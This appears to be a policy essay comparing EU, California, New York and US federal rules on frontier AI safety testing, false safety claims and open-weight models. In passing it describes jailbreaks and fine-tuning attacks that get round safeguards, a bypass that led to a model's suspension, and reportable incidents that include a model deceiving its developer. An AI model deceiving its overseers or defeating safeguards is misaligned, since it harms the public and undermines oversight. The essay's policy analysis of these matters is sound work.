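Some laws use computing power as a stand-in for capability because it is easier to measure. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have duties under this rule, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Computing power also doesn't reflect what a developer left out of the training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took as much computing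 power to train as the unfiltered one, so a computing threshold would treat them the same unless the developer could get an exemption.

The table compares the four main sets of rules.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without safeguards | Required for companies that sign the code | Left to the company's own framework | Much as in California | Government tests of hacking ability, if the company takes part |
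| Tests of safeguards | Safeguards must resist jailbreaks and fine-tuning | The company describes its approach | Much as in California | None |
| Outside access | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose it | Much as in California | Voluntary, for the government and selected partners |
| Truthful statements | To the regulator | To the public and the state, about catastrophic risk | Yes | No rule |
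| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

### The European code of practice

The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter item, counted 29 signatories in February, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. For these companies, the European Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code. Companies that haven't signed have to show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

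The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, requires companies to consider both a model's capabilities and the risk that remains after safety measures. Companies must sort risks into tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin, partly to allow for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The margin addresses the problem of the 200 attackers in principle, but the chapter gives no figure for it.

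The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", but it doesn't define "sufficiently" by hours of expert effort, success rates or any other measure. A regulator therefore has to decide what is sufficient. Anthropic could argue that several days of work by top experts is enough for Fable, while a critic could answer that the UK's AI Security Institute got single answers about hacking within hours.

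The code is much more specific about evidence. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, one appendix requires testers to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match what likely attackers could do, including fine-tuning. Before release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report that compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This is close to the reporting that Bowen and colleagues asked for, except that companies publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

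Companies must also let independent evaluators test a model before release, unless it is comparably safe to one already assessed or the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. After release, they must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They may not retaliate against these evaluators, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator with this access could detect hidden weakening like Anthropic's original limits on Fable 5. But the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so not every critic gets access.

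The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines are capped at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can also ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, but will try "technical compliance dialogues" first.

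The Act also allows fines for giving the Commission misleading information when it asks. To detect this, the AI Office needs to know what happened inside the company. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel through which employees can report violations. This channel may be one of the more useful tools against safety washing, because employees, unlike outsiders, can often tell whether a thousand hours of testing took place.

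### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is weaker on testing but goes further on public statements. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Each must publish a safety framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company chooses the thresholds and the tests. It could comply without testing a helpful-only model, provided it hadn't promised to in its framework.

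Companies also have to publish the results of their risk assessments and disclose any role outside evaluators played, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). They don't have to use outside evaluators. About every three months, they must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state keeps these assessments confidential.

SB 53's rule against false claims is the part of the law closest to a ban on safety washing. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a developer may not make "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good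 faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The rule's main limit is that it covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim that a chatbot won't help plan a smaller attack could fall outside the rule.

The law's baseline is stricter than the one Anthropic used to defend Fable. It excludes information only if people can already find it in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". So a company that had to show its model provided no new information couldn't do so by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer.

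Under SB 53, companies can also face penalties for breaking their own frameworks, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This gives published promises legal force, but gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, which would be a much stronger defence in court than in public debate.

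A bypass that hurts nobody generally isn't a reportable incident. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists reportable categories that include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Amazon's finding about Fable apparently would not have qualified.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature had passed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide how much safeguards count when judging the risk that remained. The version agreed with the governor follows California's approach. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can sue over missing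 reports or false statements. New York is also creating an office to oversee these companies.

Congress could override some of these state laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

### The executive order of June 2

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* also classifies models by capability, but only in hacking. It tells agencies to create a classified process to "assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

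All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order contains nothing about biological weapons, testing safeguards or whether companies' claims are true. Ten days after the president signed it, his administration suspended Fable over a safeguard.

The framework that followed in August is harder to assess because the White House hasn't published it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed in September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reported that officials hadn't let companies copy or photograph the final text. One source summed up the definition of a new frontier model as "you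 know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result was a "de facto licensing regime". The secrecy is also a problem for people who want stricter rules. If a company announces that the government has reviewed its model, customers can't find out whether anyone tested the safeguards or only measured how well the model hacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI on faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify, but a secret review gives them no such evidence.

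### When a company's safety claims are false

Older laws also apply to safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so it can't advertise a safeguard first and test it later.

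The clearest precedents concern products that didn't perform as promised:

- In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detect weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.
- In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when tests put it at 53 percent on general text.
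- In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI summaries of patient records contained fewer than one severe error per 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

The Texas case is the most relevant because it concerned a published error rate for a language model. A false claim that a chatbot refuses 99.9 percent of dangerous requests could be challenged in the same way. But many safety claims, like Anthropic's figure of over 1,000 hours of testing, are true and still leave a false impression. A regulator would have to show that the launch post misled reasonable readers and that this affected their decisions. The fuller account in the system card would help Anthropic's defense, though a disclosure that few people read doesn't always excuse a misleading headline.

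People can also sue if a safeguard fails and someone is hurt. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, alleging defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A failure-to-warn claim fits a safeguard that works better in short tests than in real use, but the family still has to prove that the failure contributed to his death.

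Investors can also sue under the main US rule on securities fraud, but they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, that they relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. So far regulators have mostly pursued exaggerated claims about AI's abilities. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them for overstating their use of AI.

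Safety claims could matter to investors too, since the government took Anthropic's best product off the market over a single bypass. The rules are stricter for a company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has applied to do. If its registration documents contain an important false statement, buyers can generally sue the company without proving intent. But courts usually treat statements like "we take safety seriously" as too vague to be false, and a company that warns investors that its safeguards may fail has largely protected itself. These laws therefore encourage companies to publish frank system cards and keep their slogans vague, but they don't stop a company from selling a dangerous product that it describes honestly.

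### Open-weight models

Rules that depend on a company's classifiers can't work for a model that people run on their own machines. The EU's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk, and the code tells companies to consider how they distribute a model when they choose safeguards. On a strict reading, a company releasing the weights of a very dangerous model must show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning, but no published method reliably makes them do so. The power to recall a model is also of little use once thousands of people have a copy.

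The United States did the opposite and left open models out of its August framework. Officials told companies that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who sees "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models". The exemption therefore covers the models that American regulators have the least control over.

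The public dispute began in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered a response that included sanctions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies warned officials about powerful open models. The two companies would gain from restrictions on open rivals, and critics including David Sacks objected.

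On July 24 a large group of companies answered with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. They oppose a ban because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that outsiders can examine open models and fix their weaknesses, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which signed late.

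Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On July 27, Dario Amodei wrote for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless as a safety measure because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

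Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about who benefits from wide access. He thinks a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The signatories' examples come mostly from software, where a defender who finds a flaw can repair it. Hugging Face's experience supports them on software, but software is a poor guide to defending against biological weapons.

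Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is less neutral than it sounds, because it could amount to a ban on open-weight models above a certain level of capability. He writes that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models. If so, one with a serious dangerous capability would probably fail any strict test, though banning such models may be the right policy. Amodei acknowledges that the requirement would also have to apply to developers in China, and he thinks this may be possible for biological weapons.

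The Next Web calls Anthropic's position coherent but "extremely convenient". The White House has accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to train K3, so Anthropic has a commercial grievance as well as a safety concern. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds Anthropic's security concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour large companies. The law firm would base regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls, not on openness alone.

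Data filtering could ease part of this conflict, because its effects remain when the company publishes the model's weights. A regulator might let a developer release an open model if restoring its missing biological knowledge took enough money and expertise. Deciding how much is enough is difficult, because one skilled person can share a retrained copy with everyone else. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to deter the most capable person who might retrain and share the model. Retraining a *Deep Ignorance* model costs roughly $50, which is far too low by that standard, although finding suitable data would add to the cost.

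Filtering can't do much about hacking skills, which models pick up as they learn to program. It also can't change the weights of Kimi K3, which are already public, or help when a developer declines to filter. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as another way to make open models safer. If such methods work in large models, developers could publish useful models without their most dangerous parts, which would reduce the conflict between openness and safety.

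### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, think it is mostly a mistake for regulators to concentrate on models. Their 2024 essay compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their examples include phishing and disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards, so even a model that never writes anything false could help produce disinformation.

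They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary bioengineering, and a model would have to refuse nearly all of them to be safe. The hardest steps, such as obtaining materials and growing cultures, happen in a laboratory.

They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that the model can't detect whether the person consented.

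Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for testing models as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and they want outsiders to lead it. A developer that discovers a serious misuse it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it has a reason not to search thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

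In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agrees with parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but rejects their general rule. He writes that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their rule, so they and O'Keefe disagree mainly about how common the exceptions are.

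Later evidence partly supports each side. Leaving specialised virology out of training makes a model less useful to an attacker wherever it runs, which supports O'Keefe. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that models add little to what is on the internet has also held up badly, given what Anthropic has conceded about Fable 5.1 and biological weapons. Their argument fits hacking much better, as Hugging Face found when the classifiers couldn't tell that the company was a defender.

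A law can attach duties to a model's capabilities even if most users would never misuse them. A government can, for example, require a licence to sell explosives without assuming that every buyer is a bomber. Regulators can likewise use a capability test to identify which models need monitoring or which defences to prepare, even if the test doesn't prove that a model is safe or unsafe.

### Train less, prove more, or prepare

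People who agree that dangerous abilities survive behind breakable safeguards still disagree about policy. Some want to limit what developers train into models in the first place. This addresses the problem most directly, and it is the only approach that still helps after someone steals or publishes the weights. It is most plausible for narrow knowledge with few legitimate users. For hacking, a serious limit would mean holding back programming and general reasoning too, and it would deny defenders the models they use to find flaws before attackers do. To verify that a company had left something out, a regulator would need to test how easily the model relearns it and have another model for comparison.

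Other proposals would let developers keep dangerous capabilities in their models if they prove that the safeguards hold. This preserves the benefits for vetted users and suits models that run on a company's own servers. But if regulators took "prove" literally, no company could comply, and nearly every leading model would have to be withdrawn.

A workable standard would specify how long a model's safeguards must stop independent experts from getting it to complete a dangerous task, and how quickly the company must detect and fix any failure of those safeguards. It should also require companies to count the legitimate requests they block. The EU's code has many of the necessary requirements but doesn't set the numbers.

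These safeguards protect the public only until a similar model is available without them. Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, and many of those models have open weights. If that continues, even a perfect classifier on an American model would protect the public for only months, and how people use that time matters more than whether the classifier would have lasted ten years.

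That is the case for accepting that capabilities will spread and strengthening society's defences. Better software security protects against attackers whichever model they use. Much of the June executive order takes this approach. It sets up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute patches, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Early access to new models also gives defenders a head start, but only if testers measure what the models can do without safeguards, so that defenders know which attacks to prepare for.

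The greatest dangers take the longest to defend against. A browser update can reach most users within weeks, but a hospital may keep an old machine for a decade, and a new vaccine takes too long to develop during an outbreak. This makes limits on training more attractive for biology than for software, even if they only delay the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour outside defences, admit that these impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of it because they profit from the beneficial uses, but wrote that there was no legal tool to make them pay.
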